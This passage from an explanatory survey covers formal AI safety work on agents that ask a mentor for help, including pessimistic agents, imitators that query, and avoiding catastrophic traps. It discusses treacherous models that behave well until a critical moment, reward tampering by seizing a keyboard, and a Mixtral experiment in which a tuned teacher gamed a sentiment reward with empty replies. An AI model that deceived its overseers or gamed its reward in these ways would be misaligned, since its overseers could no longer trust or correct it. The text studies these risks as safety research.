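It can't account for how referral itself changes clinicians' readings, because the clinicians in its training data read every scan. If software clears two-thirds of scans as low-risk, cancer becomes almost three times as common in the remaining scans. Radiologists who know this may recall more women, which could be one reason recalls rose in the smaller trial. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, on a referral system for liver disease, also warns that seeing AI results can bias radiologists without their noticing. CoDoC avoids this bias by sending referred cases through the usual workflow without the AI's diagnosis, but clinicians then go without the help that radiologists in MASAI received.

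The last assumption is that clinicians have time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists, who already read hundreds of images a week. Referring only the hard scans should ease the shortage, but probably by less than the drop in readings suggests, because hard scans are likely to take longer than easy ones. The formula also applies the same penalty to every referral, however long the queue, even if the radiologist is too tired or rushed by the fiftieth referral of the afternoon to read it properly.

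If a clinic can handle only a certain number of referrals, the model should refer the cases where the clinician's advantage is largest, which may not be the ones where the model's confidence is lowest. Suppose a radiologist has time to read one more scan, and there are two to choose from. The model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on the first and the radiologist 65 per cent. On the second, the model has an 85 per cent chance and the radiologist 98 per cent. Chow's rule with d = 0.1 would refer both and gives no reason to prefer the second. Choosing the scan with the lowest model confidence would send the first and prevent 0.05 errors on average, while sending the second would prevent 0.13.

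## The pessimistic agent with a mentor

Unlike a hospital, which can check a referral rule against thousands of old scans, the designers of an agent that acts in the open world have no record of its worst mistakes and may not be able to list them in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a pessimistic agent for this situation, with a mentor to show it new things. The design is purely mathematical, and nobody can run it on a realistic problem because it needs unlimited computing power.

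### How the agent chooses

The agent has a posterior over a possibly infinite list of world-models. The models can depend on the whole history, so situations don't have to repeat. Each world-model gives every policy a value between 0 and 1, equal to its expected future reward with later rewards counting for less.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would average these values over all the world-models. The pessimistic agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a number β. It then follows the policy whose worst value among the kept models is highest. This best worst-case value is

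Y = max over policies π of [ min over kept models ν of V(π, ν) ].

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a footbridge it has never used or take its usual road. It has three world-models. In the first the bridge is a good shortcut, in the second it leads to a long detour, and in the third it collapses.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of the bridge | Value of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
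| Detour | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Collapse | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of all three | | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Worst case, β = 0.85 | | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The bridge is better on average. With β = 0.85, the robot keeps the first two models, whose probabilities add up to 0.9, and takes the road. It ignores the possibility of a collapse, which it would consider only if β were at least 0.9. With β = 0.5, it would keep only the first model and cross the bridge.

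### When the agent defers

On its own, the robot might never learn that the bridge is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent defer to a mentor at any step. The agent keeps a second set of hypotheses, called mentor-models, about how the mentor chooses actions, and updates them whenever the mentor acts.

At each step the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior probabilities. It calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It also draws a positive random number Z, and it defers if

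X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Suppose the robot draws the shortcut model and a mentor-model in which the mentor takes the bridge three times out of four. Then X = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Since Y = 0.5, the robot defers if Z is below 0.3. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, this happens 15 per cent of the time. With either of the other world-models, X would be below 0.5 and the robot would not defer. If it is certain about the mentor-model, its chance of deferring at this step is therefore 0.6 × 15 = 9 per cent. At that rate, it has about a 90 per cent chance of deferring at least once in 25 such steps.

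This rule differs from the one in the first section because asking carries no penalty. The agent asks when the mentor might do better than the agent's own worst case, and stops when that no longer seems likely. The agent also always defers when Y = 0, which covers cases where every policy could turn out to be worthless.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's to within any margin, however small, and the probability that the agent queries the mentor goes to 0. They assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models, and that the agent's rewards always lie between some small positive number and 1.

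In rough outline, as observations accumulate, each world-model either loses all its probability or comes to predict the results of the agent's behaviour correctly. If the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin, X would keep exceeding Y by about that margin, and the agent would keep deferring. It would then see the results of the mentor's choices often enough for all the kept models to value them correctly. The worst-case value of copying the mentor would then be higher than Y, which is impossible because Y is already the highest worst-case value of any policy. Once the mentor has no advantage left, X rarely exceeds Y + Z and the queries die out. The positive minimum reward ensures that Y = 0 happens only finitely many times.

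The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose heads, which earns 1, or tails, which earns 0.5, so it averages 0.75. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. For realistic problems, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument that the agent would outperform people. They argue that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent can exploit any pattern that its evidence supports with more than 99 per cent confidence, and they suspect that people miss many such patterns.

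These results are weaker than they may seem. They allow the agent to do worse than its mentor for any finite length of time. Plaut and colleagues add that the guarantee is the kind described in the first section that ignores past errors. If the robot breaks a wheel in its first week, it only has to do as well as a mentor would with a broken robot. A separate theorem covers preventing the damage.

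### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's Probably Respecting Precedent theorem covers any event that a program could recognize from the agent's history and its next action, such as the robot flooding a building. For any such event, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never take the action that makes the event happen for the first time, so either the mentor takes that action or the event never happens. Designers don't need to describe the event, or even to have thought of it.

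The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that is identical until the event happens and gives a reward of 0 at every step from then on. Before the event, both models make the same predictions, so the twin's probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined probability of less than 1 − β, so the agent must have kept the twin if its probability exceeds 1 − β. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else, or defers to the mentor if every other action also has a worst-case value of 0.

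By bad luck, the true model's probability could fall so far that the agent drops the twin. The chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value w is at most 1/k, which gives

probability that the agent respects the precedent ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and the twin is a thousandth as probable. To keep the risk at 1 per cent, β must be 0.9999999. With β = 0.99, the formula gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take every action at first, so that the true model's probability is high when the agent takes over. If that probability reaches 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

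A β this high also makes the agent wary of harmless new events. Crossing a particular bridge for the first time, for example, has a twin, and if the agent keeps that twin, it will not cross until the mentor has. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, although Gaskett's agent had no mentor.

The theorem's guarantee also no longer covers an event once it has happened. If the mentor drives through a red light once and still earns a reward, the prediction of the twin for that event has proved false, and the agent may drive through a red light later.

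A less obvious gap is that the theorem covers only the final action. Suppose an observer watches the coin-tossing example, and the event is that he becomes 99 per cent sure the coin isn't fair. Cohen and Hutter show that this eventually happens with probability 1 at every level of pessimism. If the event is simple enough for the precedent theorem to apply, then with β near 1 the toss that convinces him is almost certainly the mentor's. An agent could therefore bring an event within one action of happening and leave the mentor to take that action. So the mentor must act safely in the situations the agent creates as well as in familiar ones.

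Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose a person types in the rewards at a keyboard. In one plausible world-model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, and in another, it is how satisfied the person is. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both models, and seizing the keyboard is worth very little in the second. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as a motivation for pessimism and warn against treating it as settled.

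### An imitator that asks

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) adapts the idea to an agent that has no reward and tries to act as its mentor would. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent received a new car after every crash. The agent in this paper must learn without restarts.

The imitator needs no world-models. It ranks its mentor-models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total for that model and all the more probable ones, so it keeps more models when α is smaller. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the remaining probability. The mentor then picks the action.

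Suppose α = 0.1 and there are two mentor-models, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the imitator keeps both.

| | First mentor-model | Second mentor-model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Action B | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Action C | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Query the mentor | | | 40% |

This rule separates the two kinds of uncertainty from the first section. If both models predicted that the mentor would choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin, the minimums would add up to 1 and the imitator would toss the coin itself. It asks only when the models' predictions differ, which is a sign of missing knowledge.

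As long as the mentor's true policy is among the kept models, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the mentor would be, so it never does anything the mentor would never do. If the true policy has prior probability w, it stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this bound is 99 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the number of queries. If θ(t) is the probability of a query at step t and n is the number of available actions, then

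expected sum over all t of θ(t)³ ≤ (n / α³) · (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, θ(t) must go to 0. The total number of queries can still grow without bound, but no faster than T^(2/3), which is sublinear.

But the constant is so large that, with three actions and the values of w and α above, the imitator could query at every one of its first 7 × 10¹⁹ or so steps without breaking the bound. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are very unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator. With the same values, their bound on an event's probability under the imitator is below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than 1 in 10 to the power of about 1.8 million. They call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

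In a toy experiment, the imitator did far better than the bounds guarantee. It acted as a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specified four features, such as a Michelin star or vegetarian options, and the imitator had to learn how often each client wanted each one. It started with about half a million mentor-models. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly didn't follow their preferences. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the mentor an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients asked for a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the mentor handled about 4 per cent of the requests. This is encouraging, but the true mentor was always among the models the imitator started with.

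No list will contain an exact match for a real mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such a match is often unrealistic, and that they can't give general advice on choosing α because the right value depends on w, which is unknown.

### The debate over inner alignment

Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presented an early version of the imitator as a step towards solving the inner alignment problem. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", uses it for the problem of preventing a well-known danger in AI safety, that training might select a model that has goals of its own and behaves well only until it has a chance to pursue them. In Cohen's setting, the danger is a mentor-model that predicts the mentor perfectly for years and then predicts something catastrophic at a critical moment. An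 imitator that trusted its best model would take the predicted action, but Cohen's imitator would notice that other plausible models disagree and ask the mentor.

Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the agent as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, and that the models it selects can still be treacherous. Hubinger withdrew the objection, but still believed that most of the danger comes from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating. Vanessa Kosoy considered those differences a separate problem, and thought that a solution for perfect Bayesians would still be valuable.

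The theorem does seem to address treacherous models, but only for an agent that can consider every hypothesis at once. Developers who train a neural network usually end up with one model and have no others to compare it with. Kosoy suggested training several networks and checking whether their outputs agree. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, in which case they might all fail together.

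In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano objected to the number of queries the agent might need. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable hypotheses about the mentor, one of them true, and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, all 999 false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis dissents and the rest are right. The agent always sees one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others and can't tell whether the dissenter is the true one, so it has to ask every time. In general, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w might be less than 1 in 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

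Cohen agreed with the reasoning and added that his own bound was even worse, but he called the scenario "pretty preposterous". He expected most false hypotheses to make mistakes early, so each observation would eliminate a large share of them.

Kosoy then sketched a method for the simpler case of two possible actions and a mentor who never acts at random. She assumed that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ and that all the treacherous ones together have at most ε. The agent acts without asking if all the remaining hypotheses agree, or if those in favour of one action outweigh those in favour of the other by more than ε, since the treacherous hypotheses can't then have changed which action has more weight. The number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and δ at 1 in a million, this is about 1,000 queries, whereas Christiano's scenario could require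 a million.

Christiano accepted that this settled the question for such mentors if ε/δ is small, but he thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen thought that honest models would usually be simpler, and therefore more probable, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the ratio, so both sides relied mainly on intuition.

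Cohen and Hutter continued the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. One scenario they address is Christiano's, in which an imitator takes seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data in order to slip in a harmful "mistake" later. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to choose which world to imitate, and that a hypothesis with the same way of choosing the world but without the beings is simpler and explains the data equally well. They note that Christiano considers his argument possible rather than likely.

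### Staying close to an imitator

A pure imitator has little prospect of doing much better than its mentor. A common compromise is to train an agent for reward while penalizing it for straying from an imitator. Developers of language models do this when they start with a base model, trained to predict human text, and then tune it with reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average over the tuned model's own choices of

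log( probability under the tuned model / probability under the base model ).

If the tuned model always does something that the base model does 1 time in 22,026, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 22,026, or about 10 nats. If the base model never does it, the divergence is infinite.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this constraint is weak when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, because such an imitator only approximates the people it learned from. Suppose those people would never press a certain button, but the imitator assigns a 1 per cent chance that they would. A tuned model that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people.

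The problem becomes much worse in new situations. For every hypothesis about the human demonstrators, there is a twin that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Existing data can't distinguish the two, so a Bayesian imitator has to give the twin some probability. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the original's probability. The tuned agent can then wait for the event and switch permanently to maximizing reward, with a one-time penalty of about 14 nats. The twin here allows the agent to do something new, whereas a very similar twin in the precedent theorem prevents it.

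More training data barely helps. It covers some events that were unprecedented before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The penalty for the switch also doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps running afterward.

They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. In a chat, a tuned copy played a teacher and the untuned model played a student. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored by a small sentiment model. The whole conversation had a divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

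With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget early in the conversation to establish the silence. Staying silent after that used very little, so longer chats did not weaken the effect. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it followed this strategy only part of the time.

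GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untuned teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within its budget relative to the base model but differed from human behaviour by more than 10 nats.

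The experiment supports the claim that tuning can amplify simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It does not test the more alarming claim that near-optimal strategies are themselves simple enough to exploit this loophole, because silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal. The experiment also covers only one model in one artificial task, so it is weak evidence about tuning in general.

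### Repairing the constraint

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary base model with the imitator that asks for help. If the true mentor-model is among those it keeps, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so any agent that stays within a budget of 10 nats from the imitator is also within 10 nats of the mentor.

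Suppose the first mentor-model in the table above is true. An agent that always picks A has a divergence of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats from the imitator, but only ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats from the mentor. Always picking C gives an infinite divergence from both. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and give C a probability of 12 per cent, so the agent could always pick C with a divergence of ln(1/0.12) = 2.1 nats from that imitator, even though the mentor would never pick C.

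The stricter rule may not permit any action. If the imitator also kept a third model in which the mentor always picks C, the minimum would be 0 for every action, and no choice would fit any budget. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the agent decline to act and, ideally, hand the decision to a person. The bound on queries still applies to the imitator itself, but with constants as large as those above, it is too loose to give much assurance that the person would rarely have to step in.

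Cohen and colleagues also could not test the repair, because they had no practical way to compute the set of plausible mentor-models. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might approximate it. When a catastrophe is possible, however, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis. Hubinger's point about networks that behave alike is a reason to doubt that an ensemble would cover them all.

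## Agents that ask in order to avoid traps

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee doesn't count any damage the agent does before it performs as well as its mentor. Kosoy proves guarantees that count this damage, as do Plaut and colleagues. Heaven or Hell shows that no agent can have such a guarantee on its own, so their agents also ask a mentor.

### Learning from what the mentor is willing to do

Kosoy developed delegative reinforcement learning in forum posts from 2017 and a workshop paper from 2019. In the paper, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes the environment and the mentor, including how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The agent knows how much reward each state gives.

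The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, and works out the best policy for that hypothesis. This is posterior sampling, a standard exploration method. Kosoy adds a check before every action. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state, the agent defers to the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

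The check works because Kosoy assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions, so any action the mentor might take must be safe. An action is safe if the best achievable long-run reward is as high after it as before. A detour is safe because the agent can make up for the lost time, but driving off a cliff isn't.

The agent also drops every hypothesis whose probability falls below a small threshold. This is somewhat risky, since a dropped hypothesis could be true, but without the threshold a far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent asking for help for a very long time.

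Suppose a machine has three levers. One breaks it for good, one does nothing, and one earns a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it has six equally likely hypotheses. In all of them, the mentor avoids the lever that breaks the machine and tosses a coin to choose between the other two.

At first, each lever breaks the machine in two of the six hypotheses, so the agent defers. If the mentor pulls lever A and earns 1, A is the good lever in both remaining hypotheses, and the agent pulls it from then on. If A does nothing, either B or C could break the machine, so the agent keeps deferring until the mentor pulls the good lever. This takes two deferrals on average. The agent then earns 1 at every step, while the mentor still averages 0.5.

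A second condition lets the agent outdo the mentor. The mentor must take the best action with probability greater than some number ε. If the mentor never pulled the good lever, the agent could not learn that it was safe. Kosoy calls a mentor who meets both conditions "ε-sane". Such a mentor can be mediocre, but Kosoy still measures the agent's regret against the best possible policy.

Kosoy's agent values later rewards less, so it has an effective planning horizon of H steps. For long enough horizons, its regret is at most

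C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4) · H^(3/4),

where N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, τ reflects how much a recoverable mistake costs, and C is a constant. The number of deferrals grows like H^(1/4). With a horizon of a million steps and leaving out the other factors, the regret is about 32,000 and the agent defers about 32 times.

The quality of the mentor makes surprisingly little difference to the bound on regret. With three actions, the bound rises by a factor of only 2.1 if the mentor takes the best action 1 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, although the bound on deferrals rises almost tenfold. The number of hypotheses matters much more. With 100 hypotheses, N⁶ alone multiplies the bound on regret by 1,000. Since the agent can't lose more than H, the bound is then useless until the horizon exceeds about a trillion steps. The designers also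 have to set the length of the intervals and the threshold for dropping hypotheses to suit a particular horizon, so they must decide in advance how far ahead the agent should plan.

### Can the mentor slip?

An earlier version, in Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allows the mentor to make mistakes. Only the mentor knows the reward, and the agent has to infer it from the mentor's choices. The mentor is a "soft maximizer", who takes worse actions less often. If an action would lose a share ℓ of the achievable value, its probability is at most exp(−βℓ) times that of the mentor's most likely action, so a higher β means a more careful mentor.

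A commenter called Tom objected that such a mentor will sometimes enter a trap. Kosoy agreed but replied that the probability goes to zero as the planning horizon t grows, because the theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3). Kosoy gave essentially the three-lever example. With a horizon of a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000, so the mentor's chance of breaking the machine is at most around e^(−10,000). But pulling the idle lever once loses only a millionth of the total value, so the mentor may choose the good lever just 1 per cent more often than the idle one. The agent must watch for a long time to notice such a slight preference. Kosoy says the agent defers on the order of t^(2/3) times, then always pulls the lever that the mentor chose most often.

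Tom then argued that any positive chance of entering a trap makes regret grow in proportion to time. That is true of a fixed policy. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a trap early on, its expected loss over t steps is about t/1,000. Kosoy answered that the theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each horizon, and that both the agent and the mentor become more careful as the horizon grows. If the chance of entering a trap shrinks like 1/√t, for example, the expected loss grows like √t, which is sublinear.

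Kosoy's reply settles the mathematical point, but it depends on a kind of carefulness that people may not have. A tired operator might pull the wrong lever once in 10,000 times, however long the machine is meant to last. Over 10,000 deferrals, that error rate gives a 63 per cent chance of breaking the machine.

Another commenter explained the exponent 2/3. Suppose the agent defers when every action has an expected loss above 1/(β · t^(1/x)), for some number x. Acting alone for t steps then loses at most about t^(1 − 1/x)/β. The agent defers at most about t^(2/x) times and loses about 1/β each time because the mentor is imperfect, for a total of t^(2/x)/β. The two losses are equal when x = 3, at t^(2/3)/β each. They go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

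Tom also suspected that if a trap meant an infinite loss, the agent would always ask for help. Kosoy replied that rewards in this setting are bounded and discounted, so no loss is infinite and the agent can accept a small enough risk. Always deferring would also be a poor policy, since the mentor earns only about half of what the machine can produce.

In October 2017, Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* introduced the conditions that the later paper uses. The agent now sees the reward. The mentor no longer has to prefer the best action, but must never take a catastrophic one. This removes Tom's problem by assumption. Kosoy called the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", since the mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe.

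*New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions two results that the paper itself omits. Under certain assumptions, the agent never lets anyone tamper with its reward or with the mentor's advice. In another variant, it can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not handle alone.

### When small risks multiply

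Kosoy's agent needs a list of every possible environment. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues remove this requirement and leave out ordinary rewards to focus on safety. At each step, the agent receives an input, such as an X-ray, and either picks an action or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

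An average would be misleading here. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has an excellent average, but its chance of surviving is 37 per cent over 1,000 steps (0.999^1000) and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 steps. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million steps, it would need to keep the risk at each step to about 1 in 100 million.

Sublinear regret is therefore not enough. If the risk at each step is 1/√T in a run of T steps, it goes to zero as runs get longer, but the risks add up to √T and the agent almost certainly fails. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero, where regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. This is possible, even though losses can only accumulate during a run, because the agent takes more care in longer runs, as in Kosoy's reply to Tom.

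The agent never observes its payoffs. Plaut and colleagues point out that in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to cases it hasn't asked about.

For this they assume what they call local generalization. Each input is a point in a space with n dimensions, and an action that the mentor recommends for one input must be nearly as safe for similar inputs. If x is the current input and x′ is an earlier one, then

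| payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Their example is a spot on an X-ray, which probably carries a similar risk of cancer whether it measures 3 or 3.1 millimetres. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor treated the smaller one adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

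But the risk might jump at exactly 3 millimetres. Plaut and colleagues answer that the two spots are then not really similar, and that a better encoding would place them far apart. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy in principle, but it moves the difficulty to measuring distance. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or the value of L, but it needs to know how far the current input is from the ones it has asked about. If it measures a distance of 0.1 when the true distance is large, it will go ahead when it should ask.

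### Why similarity alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, if the number of queries is sublinear, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This means there are problems where the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain to fail.

In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle. An agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in another. Both actions are safe at the borders between sections, so the safe action can switch there without violating local generalization.

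Suppose L = 1 and there are 10,000 sections. A wrong action then has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so over a million steps it picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. These risks add up to 11.25, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be well above the number of queries, so that the agent usually has to guess. It must also be well below the number of steps, because with one section per step, each wrong action would do so little harm that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have a reasonable chance of surviving.

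The mentor in this proof can follow any pattern, so the agent can't infer a general rule from the answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. One standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching each possible combination of answers. Suppose the mentor orders a biopsy for every spot above some cut-off size. No policy of this kind orders a biopsy for a small spot but not for a larger one, so the class has a VC dimension of 1, and the agent can use the answers to narrow down the cut-off.

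A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. They show that some classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension are still manageable, but leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough against such an adversary.

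### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. It queries the mentor at randomly chosen steps and uses the answers to update the weights. On other steps, it picks a policy at random, favoring those with higher weights, and that policy proposes an action.

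The second part checks the proposed action. The agent searches the earlier inputs where it asked about an unfamiliar case for the nearest one where the mentor chose that action. If there is none, or it is too far away, the agent asks the mentor.

Suppose the mentor has ordered a biopsy for a 6 mm spot and told the agent to leave a 2 mm spot alone. When Hedge proposes an action, the agent compares the new spot with the nearest one for which the mentor chose that action, and asks if their sizes differ by more than 0.5 mm. If Hedge proposes leaving a 2.1 mm spot alone, the agent does so. If Hedge proposes the same for a 4 mm spot, the agent asks, because the nearest spot that the mentor left alone was 2 mm smaller. The agent also asks if Hedge proposes leaving a 5.9 mm spot alone, even though it has seen a 6 mm spot, because the mentor chose a biopsy for that one.

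Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. When the agent takes a wrong action, it is one the mentor chose for a similar input, so by local generalization it can't be much more dangerous than the right one. The total harm is at most the number of mistakes times the maximum harm from each, and this product goes to zero as T grows. This bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, because the agent never sees the payoffs and so can't adapt to them.

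Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over T steps is T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries. With n = 10, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 queries, so the agent asks on most steps and still has no useful guarantee.

The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can do a high-stakes task safely, it may be better not to use an agent for it.

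### From survival to reward

An agent with a job to do must do it while staying safe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are permanent. They use three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The construction starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and receives the correct action after every prediction. The first reduction makes it ask at random steps and learn only from those answers. The second adds the distance check, so that the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. The third shows that an agent with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with no further change to the algorithm.

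Here is how the numbers work out for n = 1 and a million steps, again leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Random queries | 32,000 |
| Steps on which the prediction is wrong | 32 |
| Largest distance at which the agent acts without asking | 0.001 |
| Total added risk of catastrophe | 32 × 0.001 = 0.032 |
| Regret in reward | 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000 |

The third reduction is surprising because an agent can often avoid catastrophe by standing still, which earns nothing. But the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so Plaut and colleagues can choose one in which "catastrophe" means failing to reach states as good as the mentor would have reached. Standing still then counts as a catastrophe whenever the mentor would have moved to a better state.

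Their proof splits the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. The first loss is at most T times the regret from avoiding catastrophe, which explains the large multiplication in the last row of the table.

Both the regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is sublinear for every n, but only just when n is large:

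| Dimension n | Regret or queries in a million steps | Steps until the rate falls to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 320,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The reason is that the agent has to ask questions throughout the space of possible situations. To have an answer within 0.1 of every point on a line of length 1, it needs about 5 questions. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a grid with the same spacing would need 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million. These are worst-case figures, and a real agent might meet only a small part of the space. But ten dimensions is not many to describe a hospital patient or a busy road.

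Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They point to the number of questions it asks and to the assumptions that the agent observes the state completely and measures distances perfectly. Measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

### Comparing the three agents

| | Kosoy, 2019 | Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 |
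|---|---|---|---|
| States or inputs | Finitely many | Can be infinitely many | Can be infinitely many |
| Goal | Discounted reward | Avoiding catastrophe | Total reward |
| Regret measured against | Best possible policy | Mentor, on the same inputs | Mentor, in a separate run |
| Mentor | Always safe, sometimes takes the best action | Any policy in a known, learnable class | Any policy in a known, learnable class |
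| Main computation | Posterior over a list of hypotheses | Weights on candidate policies, distances | Weights on candidate policies, distances |

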